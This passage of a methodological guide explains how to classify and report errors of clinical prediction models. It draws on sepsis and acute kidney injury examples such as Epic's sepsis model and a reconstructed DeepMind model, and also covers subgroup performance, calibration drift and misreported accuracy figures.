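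4. Mix in some correct alerts and some patients whom the model rightly left unflagged, so that reviewers do not know which cases are errors.
5. Give each record to at least two clinicians who did not build the model. They first read it only up to the time of the prediction, and note what staff knew and what they themselves would have expected. Then they read the rest.
6. Ask each reviewer to choose a class of error from a written list and to judge the possible harm, without seeing the other reviewer's answers or the model's explanation of its score.
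7. Report the number of errors in each class, how often the reviewers agreed, and the harm that could follow.

How a study chooses which errors to describe determines what the descriptions can show. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* describes a random sample of 30 false alerts from each system tested, which two radiologists independently sorted into six types. A sample like this gives a rough idea of how common each type is. *Hyperchloremia in critically ill patients*, a study of patients with too much chloride in the blood, describes the model's five most confident false alerts and five most confident missed cases. In two of the false alerts, the patient's chloride had been 109 the day before, just under the cutoff of 110. This is a useful clue, but because the cases weren't chosen at random, it doesn't show that 40% of all the false alerts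 were borderline. The ten cases also came from the training data, and Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, warn that errors on training data often have little to do with the errors a model makes in use.

A random sample of false alerts will overrepresent patients who had many of them, such as one patient with 30 when most others had one. A team that wants to describe patients should draw admissions at random and then pick one alert from each.

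Using several reviewers matters because the cause of an injury can be very hard to judge from a chart. In *Adjudication of etiology of acute kidney injury*, Koyner, Garg and colleagues (2014) asked three kidney specialists to review 67 patients who developed AKI after heart surgery. The specialists worked independently from the same forms and decided whether each patient had damaged kidney tissue, a temporary drop in blood flow to the kidneys, or an unclear cause. All three agreed on only 13 patients (19%). One diagnosed tissue damage in 73% of the patients and another in 21%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.046. If the study had used only one of these specialists, the diagnoses would have looked far more certain than they were. Reviewers will probably agree more often on whether an alert came too early, because that depends mainly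 on timestamps.

Reviewers should record their own judgments before they see the model's explanation, because it can suggest an answer. If the software lists low blood pressure as the main reason for a high score, a reviewer may find one low reading in the chart and look no further. Liu and colleagues recommend explanation tools for exploring errors, and these may well help developers find faults in the model. Developers can still use them after the reviewers have recorded their judgments.

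### Seven classes of error

| Class | Evidence for a false alert | Evidence for a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | The event occurred outside the prediction horizon | An alert came, but too early or too late to count |
| Wrong label | The original measurements meet the definition of the event | The original measurements do not meet it |
| Missing or faulty input | An input was absent, late or wrong, and correcting it removes the alert | An input was absent, late or wrong, and correcting it produces an alert |
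| Event prevented by treatment | The patient was getting worse, then received a treatment known to work and improved | Does not apply |
| Similar condition | Tests confirm another condition with the same signs | The event looked like another condition, such as long-standing kidney disease |
| Nothing new | Staff had recorded the problem or begun treating it before the alert | Does not apply |
| Unexplained | No other class has enough evidence | No other class has enough evidence |

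Some errors fit two classes. For example, an alert might come three days before an AKI in a patient whose doctors were already worried about the kidneys. The team should count such a case in the class that is less favorable to the model, here "nothing new", and note the other class.

For timing errors, a paper should give the size of the gap, as the 2019 *Nature* paper did for alerts that were less than a day too early. A paper should also set a limit on how large the gap can be.

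To show that a label is wrong, reviewers have to apply the definition of the event to the original measurements, not just search the notes for the diagnosis. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* reports a review of 10,334 hospital charts, 1,310 of which met the criteria for severe sepsis. Only 29% of the sepsis cases that the hospitals had not coded as such had sepsis named anywhere in the chart, so a reviewer who searched for the word would have confirmed the wrong label in most of them. Wrong labels can account for a large share of a good system's errors. In *The accuracy of fully-automated algorithms*, a study of programs that detect catheter-related bloodstream infections, wrong labels explained three of one program's six missed cases and two of its four false alerts.

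The class "event prevented by treatment" needs the most caution. In the imaginary hospital where staff prevented 20 of 60 injuries, treatment explains only 20 of the 110 false alerts, but the charts of many of the other 90 patients would look much the same. If the team ran the model on old records, nobody saw the alerts, so the class covers only patients whom doctors treated without being prompted by the model.

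An alert can also be correct but add nothing. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.94 in images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 in those without one. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so someone had already diagnosed it. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a correct output as an error if the model clearly produced it in a flawed way. Reviewers should therefore check correct alerts in their sample for this problem too.

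An alert was redundant if staff already knew about the sepsis, and only a note, an order or a treatment from before the alert can show that they did. Timing alone does not prove it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments, found that the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. About half the alerts therefore gave no advance warning, but some of these may still have reached a doctor who had not noticed the sepsis.

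### Explanations that excuse the model

Reviewers can easily find something wrong with a hospital patient, so those who want to justify a false alert usually can. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested a program that predicts sepsis in emergency patients. Two of them reviewed 50 of the program's false alerts, looking for a suspicion of bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Both found such a suspicion in 31 of the 50 patients (62%), and the team concluded that most patients with false alerts would benefit from the alert.

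This conclusion is much too strong. The abstract reports that 62% "had bacterial infections", but the reviewers had checked only whether an infection was suspected. If the treating doctors already suspected one, the alert may have added nothing. The program's design also made the finding likely. When a patient's risk score is in an uncertain middle range, a language model reads the notes, and the program raises an alert only if the model finds a suspected bacterial infection and ranks severe sepsis among the five most likely diagnoses. For these alerts, the reviewers were partly checking whether the program had followed its own rule. They also had no comparison group, so we don't know how many patients without an alert had a suspected infection. The program missed 28% of sepsis cases in its first test, and Shashikumar and colleagues report no similar review of the missed cases.

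*Early prediction of end-stage kidney disease using electronic health record data* (Petousis, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a better-designed review. Its model predicts kidney failure within two years, with a sensitivity of 83% and a PPV of 8.4%, or about 11 false alerts for every true one. A kidney specialist read 82 patients' records up to the time of the prediction, without knowing the outcomes, and predicted who would develop kidney failure. The specialist then reclassified most of the false positives as "clinical positives", patients who did not meet the study's definition of kidney failure but needed close monitoring. Monitoring these patients may be good medical advice, but the need for close monitoring is a much easier target than kidney failure, and the team had not set out to predict it.

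Many of the other false positives did develop kidney failure, but later, for example after 25, 26, 36 or 48 months, so some alerts were only a month or two too early and others a year or more. The team drew its sample from patients with scores close to the threshold, so the findings may not apply to false positives with higher scores.

Even an honest review can favour the model if it covers only the errors. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* describes a careful review of all 134 false positives from a program that finds recurrent lung cancer in patients' records. The researchers attributed 38 to the model and sent the other 96 to a chest radiologist. Of these, 32 were due to limitations of the study, which leaves up to 64 in which the cancer registry was wrong. Registries can also record a recurrence that never happened, so that a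 false alert counts as correct. If reviewers check only the false positives, they miss these cases, and every label they correct raises the PPV.

### What to report about missed cases

Missed cases need at least as much attention as false alerts. For each missed case, it is especially useful to report how severe it was, how soon staff recognised it without the model's help, and whether the lack of an alert could have reassured them.

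A model can miss dangerous cases even when its overall sensitivity is acceptable. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review of sepsis recognition in children, cites a study in which about a quarter of the cases of shock with low blood pressure triggered no alert. For acute kidney injury, researchers should report the KDIGO stage of each missed case and whether the patient needed dialysis or died.

Time to recognition runs from when the patient met the definition of the event to the first note, order or treatment that shows staff knew. A missing alert probably did little harm if a doctor noticed the AKI within an hour, but an alert might have changed the outcome if nobody noticed for two days. In the two emergency departments that used Epic's model, 3,180 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (59%) had no alert. This is a poor result, but the harm depends on how many of those patients doctors had already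 recognised, which the count does not measure.

A program that shows "low risk" in green is more likely to reassure a nurse falsely than one that shows nothing. If staff could see the scores, reviewers should look for notes that mention a low score and for tests that staff cancelled or postponed after seeing it. In a study of old records, nobody saw the scores, but the team can still report how low the missed patients' scores were. With a threshold of 10%, a missed patient with a score of 9% would look borderline on the screen, while one with a score of 0.5% would look safe.

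### An example with 100 false alerts and 50 missed cases

An imaginary AKI model raises 3,000 alerts on old records. Of these alerts, 1,000 are correct and 2,000 are false. The model also misses 400 episodes of AKI. Reviewers classify a random sample of 100 false alerts and 50 missed episodes.

| Class | False alerts | Missed cases | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | 24 | 8 | Staff relax too soon or act too late |
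| Wrong label | 9 | 5 | None to the patient, but the published results are wrong |
| Missing or faulty input | 11 | 12 | The same error recurs in every patient with the same gap |
| Event prevented by treatment | 3 | Does not apply | Little, if the treatment was safe |
| Similar condition | 14 | 6 | Wrong treatment, such as extra fluids in heart failure |
| Nothing new | 17 | Does not apply | Interruptions and alert fatigue |
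| Unexplained | 22 | 19 | Needless tests, or late treatment |
| **Total** | 100 | 50 | |

The row on inputs, which covers 12 of the 50 missed cases, may be the most useful to the developers. If most of these cases involved blood results that reached the record late, the hospital might catch more cases by getting results into the record faster, without changing the model.

A false alert should be recounted as correct only if its label was wrong, even when reviewers can explain it in another way. Nine of the 100 reviewed false alerts had wrong labels. Applied to all 2,000 false alerts, that rate gives 180 more correct alerts and raises the PPV from 33% to about 39%. Counting all 78 alerts that had an explanation as correct would inflate the PPV to 85%. Suppose the reviewers also check a sample of the correct alerts and find that 6% of them depend on wrong labels. That removes 60 correct alerts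 and lowers the PPV to 37%. The team should keep 33% as its main result and give 37% as a corrected estimate.

Five of the missed cases turned out not to be AKI. The other 45 break down as follows:

| Stage of AKI | Staff recognised it within 6 hours | After 6 to 24 hours | After more than 24 hours or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
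| **Total** | 18 | 14 | 13 | 45 |

The worst cases are the four patients with stage 2 or 3 AKI whom staff did not recognise within a day. They make up 8% of the sample, which suggests about 32 such patients among all 400 missed cases (95% interval about 13 to 75). The paper should briefly describe each one.

A sample of 50 missed cases can also contain no examples of a particular type of fault. If a fault causes 5% of all missed cases, there is about an 8% chance that none of the cases it caused will be in the sample.

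### An audit of a hip-fracture model

Error review is one part of a medical algorithmic audit, a safety check that Liu and colleagues propose. The auditors first define what the system is for and what harm it could do. Next they map how it fits into patients' care and list the ways it could fail. They then gather documents and data, test the system, and decide what to change. Testing includes reviewing individual errors, comparing the system's performance across groups of patients, and giving it altered or difficult inputs to see if it fails.

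The auditors also rank the possible failures. In the framework's main example, a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays, they scored each failure's severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Liu and colleagues stress that the combined score shows which risks to address first and does not measure whether a system is safe.

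In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the hip-fracture program on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The program missed nine fractures and raised one false alert, and it had a higher AUROC than five radiologists (0.994 against 0.969). The paper's text mistakenly describes all ten errors as false negatives, but readers can work out the right numbers from the sensitivity of 95.5% and the specificity of 99.5%.

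A radiologist reviewed all ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team then searched the 400 X-rays and found six with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a severely deformed hip joint. The program had been wrong on three of these six (50%), compared with seven of the other 394 (1.8%). With only six patients, the 95% interval for the 50% error rate is 19% to 81%. The team also chose this group after seeing errors in it, which tends to exaggerate the error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are not statistically reliable, and regard them as a way to discover possible dangers. That seems right, provided someone then tests the program on more patients with abnormal bones. If the problem is confirmed, Liu and colleagues suggest not using the program for patients with deformed hips, but they warn that excluding groups could give some patients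 worse care than others.

The program also missed a badly displaced fracture, which a doctor would be expected to see easily. Someone had to look at the image to find out how surprising this error was, because the comparison of patient groups did not show it. The AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures despite the miss, because a fracture can score higher than all the healthy hips and still fall below the alert threshold.

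The reviewer found a possible cause using heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the program. The program seemed to rely on a curve along the inner edge of the bone, and the broken pieces may have happened to form a similar curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sensibly add that one error is not enough to establish this. They could test the idea by collecting more fractures with the same appearance and checking whether the program misses them too.

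### Errors and harm in clinical trials

In a trial, researchers can see whether staff acted on an error and what happened to the patient, whereas a study of old records can only estimate what harm the error might cause. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 safety reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. These percentages do not show how often the devices cause harm, because nobody knows how many times staff used them without filing a report. Near misses are probably underreported, since people have less reason to report a mistake that a colleague caught in time. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

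Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, set out a plan to review randomised trials. They intended to record how often the AI made errors, how often patients came to harm and how severely, and how the researchers analysed the errors. They also planned to compare the AI's errors with what staff did, for example whether a patient received a drug that a program had wrongly recommended. Their search found 11,913 papers, and they selected 423 to read in full.

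The team planned to finish its analysis and draft the paper by July 2024, but the results do not appear to have been published. The protocol is therefore useful as a list of what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how often AI errors harm patients in trials. Kale and colleagues also point out that a trial may have had errors even if it reports none. Only 3 of the 11 studies in a 2026 review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reported any errors or malfunctions, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI. A trial report should state how many wrong outputs staff followed, how many they overruled, and what happened to the patients in each group.

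## Reporting performance in other hospitals and patient groups

In a test at three Boston-area hospitals, the second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86. Its AUROC was only 0.75 among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives results for three age groups at a single alert threshold.

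| Age | Sepsis cases | Share of stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| All | 1,049 | 3.3% | 62% | 88% | 14.5% | 0.86 |

The overall AUROC is higher than the oldest group's because many of the pairs used to calculate it consist of an old patient with sepsis and a young one without. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so a model can rank most of these pairs correctly just by giving older patients higher scores. This doesn't help a doctor tell which patients have sepsis on a ward where everyone is old.

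The model's errors also differed by age. It missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases in patients under 34 and flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis.

### Why a model performs differently elsewhere

Hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and treatments, and all of these change over the years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good result in one external test therefore describes a model's performance only at that place and time.

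Patients who resemble each other are harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for the patients' characteristics raised it to 0.68, so the greater similarity among the new patients explained about a third of the drop. A team shouldn't blame a disappointing result entirely on a different mix of patients.

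Recording habits can matter even more. A deep-learning model for finding hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67, and it dropped to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. The model had apparently relied heavily on how one health system handled patients with suspected fractures, and another hospital may handle them differently.

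In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model at one health system to predict acute kidney injury (AKI), then ran it unchanged at five others. Only 1,933 of the source system's 38,920 usable variables existed at all six systems. The AUROC for stage 2 or 3 AKI within 48 hours was 0.81 in later patients at the source and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. At one system, the AUROC for any AKI was 0.71 with the imported model and 0.83 after the researchers refitted it on local records. Those records evidently held enough information to predict AKI well, but the imported model did not make good use of it.

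Performance often drops in other hospitals, but not always. In *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020) studied about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals and found similarly high discrimination inside and outside the original hospital.

### Epic's sepsis model from 2021 to 2026

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 12%, so about seven stays had a false alert for each stay with a true one.

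Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Epic was right that hospitals should choose their own thresholds, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

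Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but did not get antibiotics in time. Finding them would have been a real benefit, though staff would have had to respond to alerts in 38 stays for each such patient. (The 183 are 7% of all the sepsis patients, not 7% of those whom clinicians missed, as Jercich writes.)

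The two sides also defined sepsis differently, so their AUROCs measure the prediction of different events. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise.

Other tests of the first version gave mixed results. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In the two emergency departments described in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, its sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. The sensitivity calculation leaves out 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came at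 the wrong time, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to 10%.

In response to a critical 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had published findings of improved patient outcomes. Both findings could be correct, since a hospital with a well-organised response can get some benefit from a weak alert. But another hospital would still need to know how many cases the alert misses.

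Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned it. To make the systems comparable, they set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%. The last row of the table is calculated from their results.

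| Result | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases included | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

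MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital shouldn't copy another's threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, for example, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it would need a local test to find out exactly how many.

The excluded cases were patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using these patients' scores. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the model's predictions, since there was hardly any time to predict sepsis. The last row is the relevant one for a hospital manager who wants to know what share of all sepsis the system will catch.

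The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, where the first had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. But staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. The alerts were live during the test, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

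A 2026 meta-analysis suggests that the sepsis model is not unusual among Epic's prediction tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of them and finds that AUROCs in outside tests varied widely and were lower than Epic's own.

### Why the reconstructed DeepMind model did worse for women

The 2019 acute kidney injury (AKI) model of Tomašev and colleagues did worse for women, and the obvious explanation is that 94% of its patients were men. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes how Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this explanation in work they first published in 2022.

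The team reconstructed aspects of DeepMind's simpler boosted-tree model rather than testing its neural network. DeepMind had not released the network, and the computers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lacked the graphics processors needed to train a similar one. Billing codes were not available for the reconstruction, which had an AUROC of 0.82 for any AKI, compared with 0.89 for DeepMind's own tree model.

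The researchers trained the model on part of 278,813 VA hospitalisations. They tested it on other VA patients and on part of 165,359 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women. For any AKI, the Michigan AUROC was about the same for women (0.85) and men (0.84). For severe AKI (stage 3 or dialysis), the AUROC was lower for women than for men at both the VA and Michigan.

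| AUROC for severe AKI | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA, original model | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| VA, after adding Michigan data | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Michigan, after adding Michigan data | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

A single score for all stages together would have hidden the problem, because at Michigan it was 0.87 for both sexes.

To add the Michigan data, the team fitted ten more trees on top of the original 160. This improved performance at Michigan and halved the gap there, but the gap at the VA widened slightly. The widening is too small to mean much. Only 94 women in the VA cohort developed severe AKI during their stay, and the 95% interval for VA women was 0.65 to 0.77 before the change and 0.63 to 0.75 after it. More importantly, training on thousands of additional women did not narrow the gap at the VA.

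The team then checked whether differences between the patients explained the model's worse performance for women at the VA. It selected a group of Michigan women who matched the VA women in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model's AUROC for severe AKI in this group was 0.86, the same as for Michigan women in general and far above the 0.69 for women at the VA. Cao concludes that differences in how VA hospitals care for women are the more likely cause. That is plausible, but the groups matched on only four characteristics and only on average, so the women could still have differed in other ways, such as their reasons for coming into hospital.

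### Small groups give uncertain results

Cao also reports that the AUROC for any AKI ranged from 0.62 to 0.99 across VA hospitals. Some of this range must be due to chance, because the average hospital had only about 45 patients with AKI in the test data. Suppose a model had a true sensitivity of 56% at all 118 hospitals, and each had 45 cases. The measured sensitivities would still probably range from below 40% to above 70%, and readers could wrongly conclude that the model worked worse at some hospitals than at others.

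With a sensitivity near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 50 events, 10 points for 100 events and 5 points for 400. A common rule of thumb is therefore to include at least 100 to 200 events in an external test. Comparing two groups requires more events, because both results are uncertain. If the sensitivity is 60% in men and 50% in women, with 100 events in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 points. Authors who report "no significant difference" between groups should give this interval, so that readers can see whether the study could have detected a serious difference.

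Results for small groups are still worth reporting. The Boston test had only 54 sepsis cases in patients under 34, but the interval for their sensitivity (24% to 49%) is well below the interval for patients over 69 (63% to 71%). Later studies can also combine small groups if the authors publish the counts. Merging groups within a study produces narrower intervals, but a good average can hide a poor result for one of the groups. Wong and colleagues, for example, put Native American, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients into one category called "other".

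### Equal sensitivity, equal PPV and calibration

If an event is more common in one group than another, a model generally can't give accurate risk estimates and also have the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups, though people often expect this of a fair model. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores two groups of 1,000 patients, and the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%.

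| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk | 100 | 20 |
| Patients at 10% risk | 300 | 180 |
| Patients at 1% risk | 600 | 800 |
| Expected events | 86 | 36 |
| Patients flagged | 400 | 200 |
| True positives | 80 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 78% |
| PPV | 20% | 14% |

Every risk estimate is right, yet group B has a lower sensitivity and a lower PPV. To raise its sensitivity to 93%, the hospital would have to flag about 550 of the patients at 1% risk, and the PPV would fall to 4.5%. To raise its PPV to 20%, the hospital could flag only 60 of the 180 patients at 10% risk, and the sensitivity would fall to 44%. The hospital could make both figures equal only by treating group A worse, for instance by passing over about 150 patients at 10% risk and flagging about 230 at 1% risk. (There are exceptions, such as a model that predicts perfectly, or groups that differ only in how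 many patients have no risk at all.)

Some of the difference that DeepMind reported between women and men may have this cause. In Cao's VA data, AKI developed in 6.0% of women's hospitalisations and 10.7% of men's, and using the same threshold for both groups tends to catch a smaller share of events in the group where they are rarer. The lower AUROC for severe AKI in women is harder to explain this way, because AUROC does not depend directly on how common the event is.

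If a hospital has chosen its threshold by weighing harms, calibration within each group should come first, since a woman and a man with the same risk should get the same response. But calibration isn't enough, because a model that gave every woman the average risk for women, say 6%, would be perfectly calibrated and would flag none of them at a 10% threshold. Authors therefore have to report all three measures and explain which differences they consider acceptable.

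### What to report for each hospital and group

TRIPOD+AI requires results by hospital only if the authors examined them, so a careful team has to go further than the guideline. For each hospital, and for each group by age, sex and race or ethnicity, a study should give:

- the number of patients and events, how often staff tested for the event, and how many patients the researchers excluded and why;
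- the threshold, and the sensitivity and PPV at that threshold, with the counts behind them;
- the ratio of observed to expected events, and a calibration plot if there are enough events;
- a 95% interval for every estimate and for the main differences between groups.

If hospitals use different thresholds, the study should also show what happens when all of them use the same one.

A study with many hospitals should also report how well the model is likely to perform at a new one. A 95% prediction interval estimates the range in which a new hospital's result would fall. A confidence interval around the average does not show this, because it gets narrower as more hospitals are included, however much they differ. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for deaths from covid-19, tested in 24 groups of patients. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to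 0.87. For the ratio of observed to expected deaths, the prediction interval was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model could therefore have predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

### Changes over time and updating the model

A model's performance can also change over time within the same hospital. In an older VA study, researchers built AKI models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with AKI fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average estimate stayed at 7.7% would have predicted 77 cases per 1,000 patients by the end, when only 62 occurred. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared seven modelling methods on VA data. Calibration worsened with all of them, though less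 with random forests and neural networks than with regression.

This gradual loss of calibration, called calibration drift, can become severe without showing up in the AUROC. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, predicted a death rate of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland at the start of a ten-year study, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%, but its AUROC had not steadily declined. A hospital should therefore check calibration regularly and report the results by year.

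*A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists the main ways to update a model: recalibrating its estimates, adjusting parts of it, adding new predictors, or refitting the whole model on new data. Recalibration needs the least data but usually leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it would not have fixed the poor AUROCs in Song's study. Full refitting can improve the ranking, but it discards the old data and may overfit if the new hospital is small.

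Recent evidence generally favours updating models locally. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes a 20-variable model that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and better after local refitting. It concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a complex design, but it compares studies with different patients, so it can't separate these effects well.

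It is less clear how much local tuning adds to Epic's second sepsis model. Wong and colleagues could not test an untuned version, because all four health systems had tuned theirs. The Boston hospitals used the untuned version, and its AUROC of 0.86 was within the tuned versions' range of 0.82 to 0.92. At a sensitivity of 62%, its PPV was 14.5%, close to Michigan's PPV of 13% at a sensitivity of 60%. Tuning may have helped each hospital more than these comparisons suggest, since the patients and the exact criteria for sepsis differed. A hospital could measure the effect of tuning by running both versions on the same patients.

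Updating a model that is already in use can also do harm. Suppose its alerts lead to treatment that prevents a third of the injuries in high-risk patients. In the new records, the model will then appear to overestimate these patients' risk, and a routine recalibration will lower their scores. Some patients will drop below the alert threshold and lose the treatment that was protecting them. A team should therefore report whether staff could see the alerts while it collected the new data, and how they responded.

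For each update, authors should report the model version, the date, the records used, and the results before and after the update on patients whose data were not used in it. They should also test the new version at the hospitals that used the old one. Cao's team did this and found that the ten extra trees that improved the model at Michigan slightly lowered its AUROC for severe AKI in both women and men at the VA.

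## Checking the claims and completeness of a finished report

Journalists who covered the 2019 acute kidney injury (AKI) paper mostly copied its numbers correctly but misdescribed them. Scientific American wrote that the algorithm predicted AKI "with 55.8 percent accuracy" and gave 90.2% as the figure for cases that later required dialysis. MedTech Dive wrote that the predictions for dialysis patients were "accurate 90% of the time", with accuracy "falling to 56%" for the whole dataset. These numbers are sensitivities, the share of AKI episodes that the model predicted, so they leave out all patients who did not develop AKI.

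Accuracy counts those patients too, so it can differ greatly from sensitivity. The model in the earlier example of 10,000 predictions, with a PPV of 33%, has a sensitivity of 50% but an accuracy of 97%, because 9,600 of its predictions are true negatives. Calling the sensitivity "accuracy" would suggest that the model is no better than a coin toss. A coin toss would also flag about half of the events, but its PPV would be only 2%.

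The 90% figure misleads in the other direction by making the alerts sound reliable. MedTech Dive also reported two wrong forecasts for every accurate one, so a careful reader could have noticed that only a third of the AKI forecasts were right. Tangermann's *This “AI Doctor” Can Predict Acute Kidney Conditions 2 Days Early* reported 90% accuracy in predicting who would need dialysis, but the alerts did not predict the need for dialysis. Fortune (2019) said the warnings came "more than 48 hours in advance", but the paper counted alerts that early as false.

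DeepMind's announcement, by Suleyman and King, left out the 55.8% and the false alerts, so a journalist who read only the announcement could not have reported either. The cardiologist Paul Leeson did better in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, writing that the AI identified "over half the patients who went on to develop kidney problems". His wording makes the denominator clear, although the paper counted episodes, not patients.

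The sentence in Scientific American could have read:

> In a test on old records from US veterans' hospitals, the algorithm predicted 55.8% of episodes of acute kidney injury, at most 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of the episodes that later led to dialysis. Two out of three alerts were false.

### Checking an abstract against the results

A reader can start by recalculating each percentage from the underlying counts. Even reviews of other people's reporting can contain mistakes. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, reviewed 62 cancer studies. In the abstract, they report that methods and results were inconsistent in 27% of the studies, but in the main text they give 15 of 62, which is 24%.

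Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, reviewed 53 studies that described 71 models. Their text gives the share of conventional models as 58.5%, but their table shows 36 of 71, or 51%. The 58.5% matches 31 of the 53 studies, so it probably has the wrong denominator. This mistake doesn't affect the review's conclusions, but a similar one in a positive predictive value could mislead a hospital.

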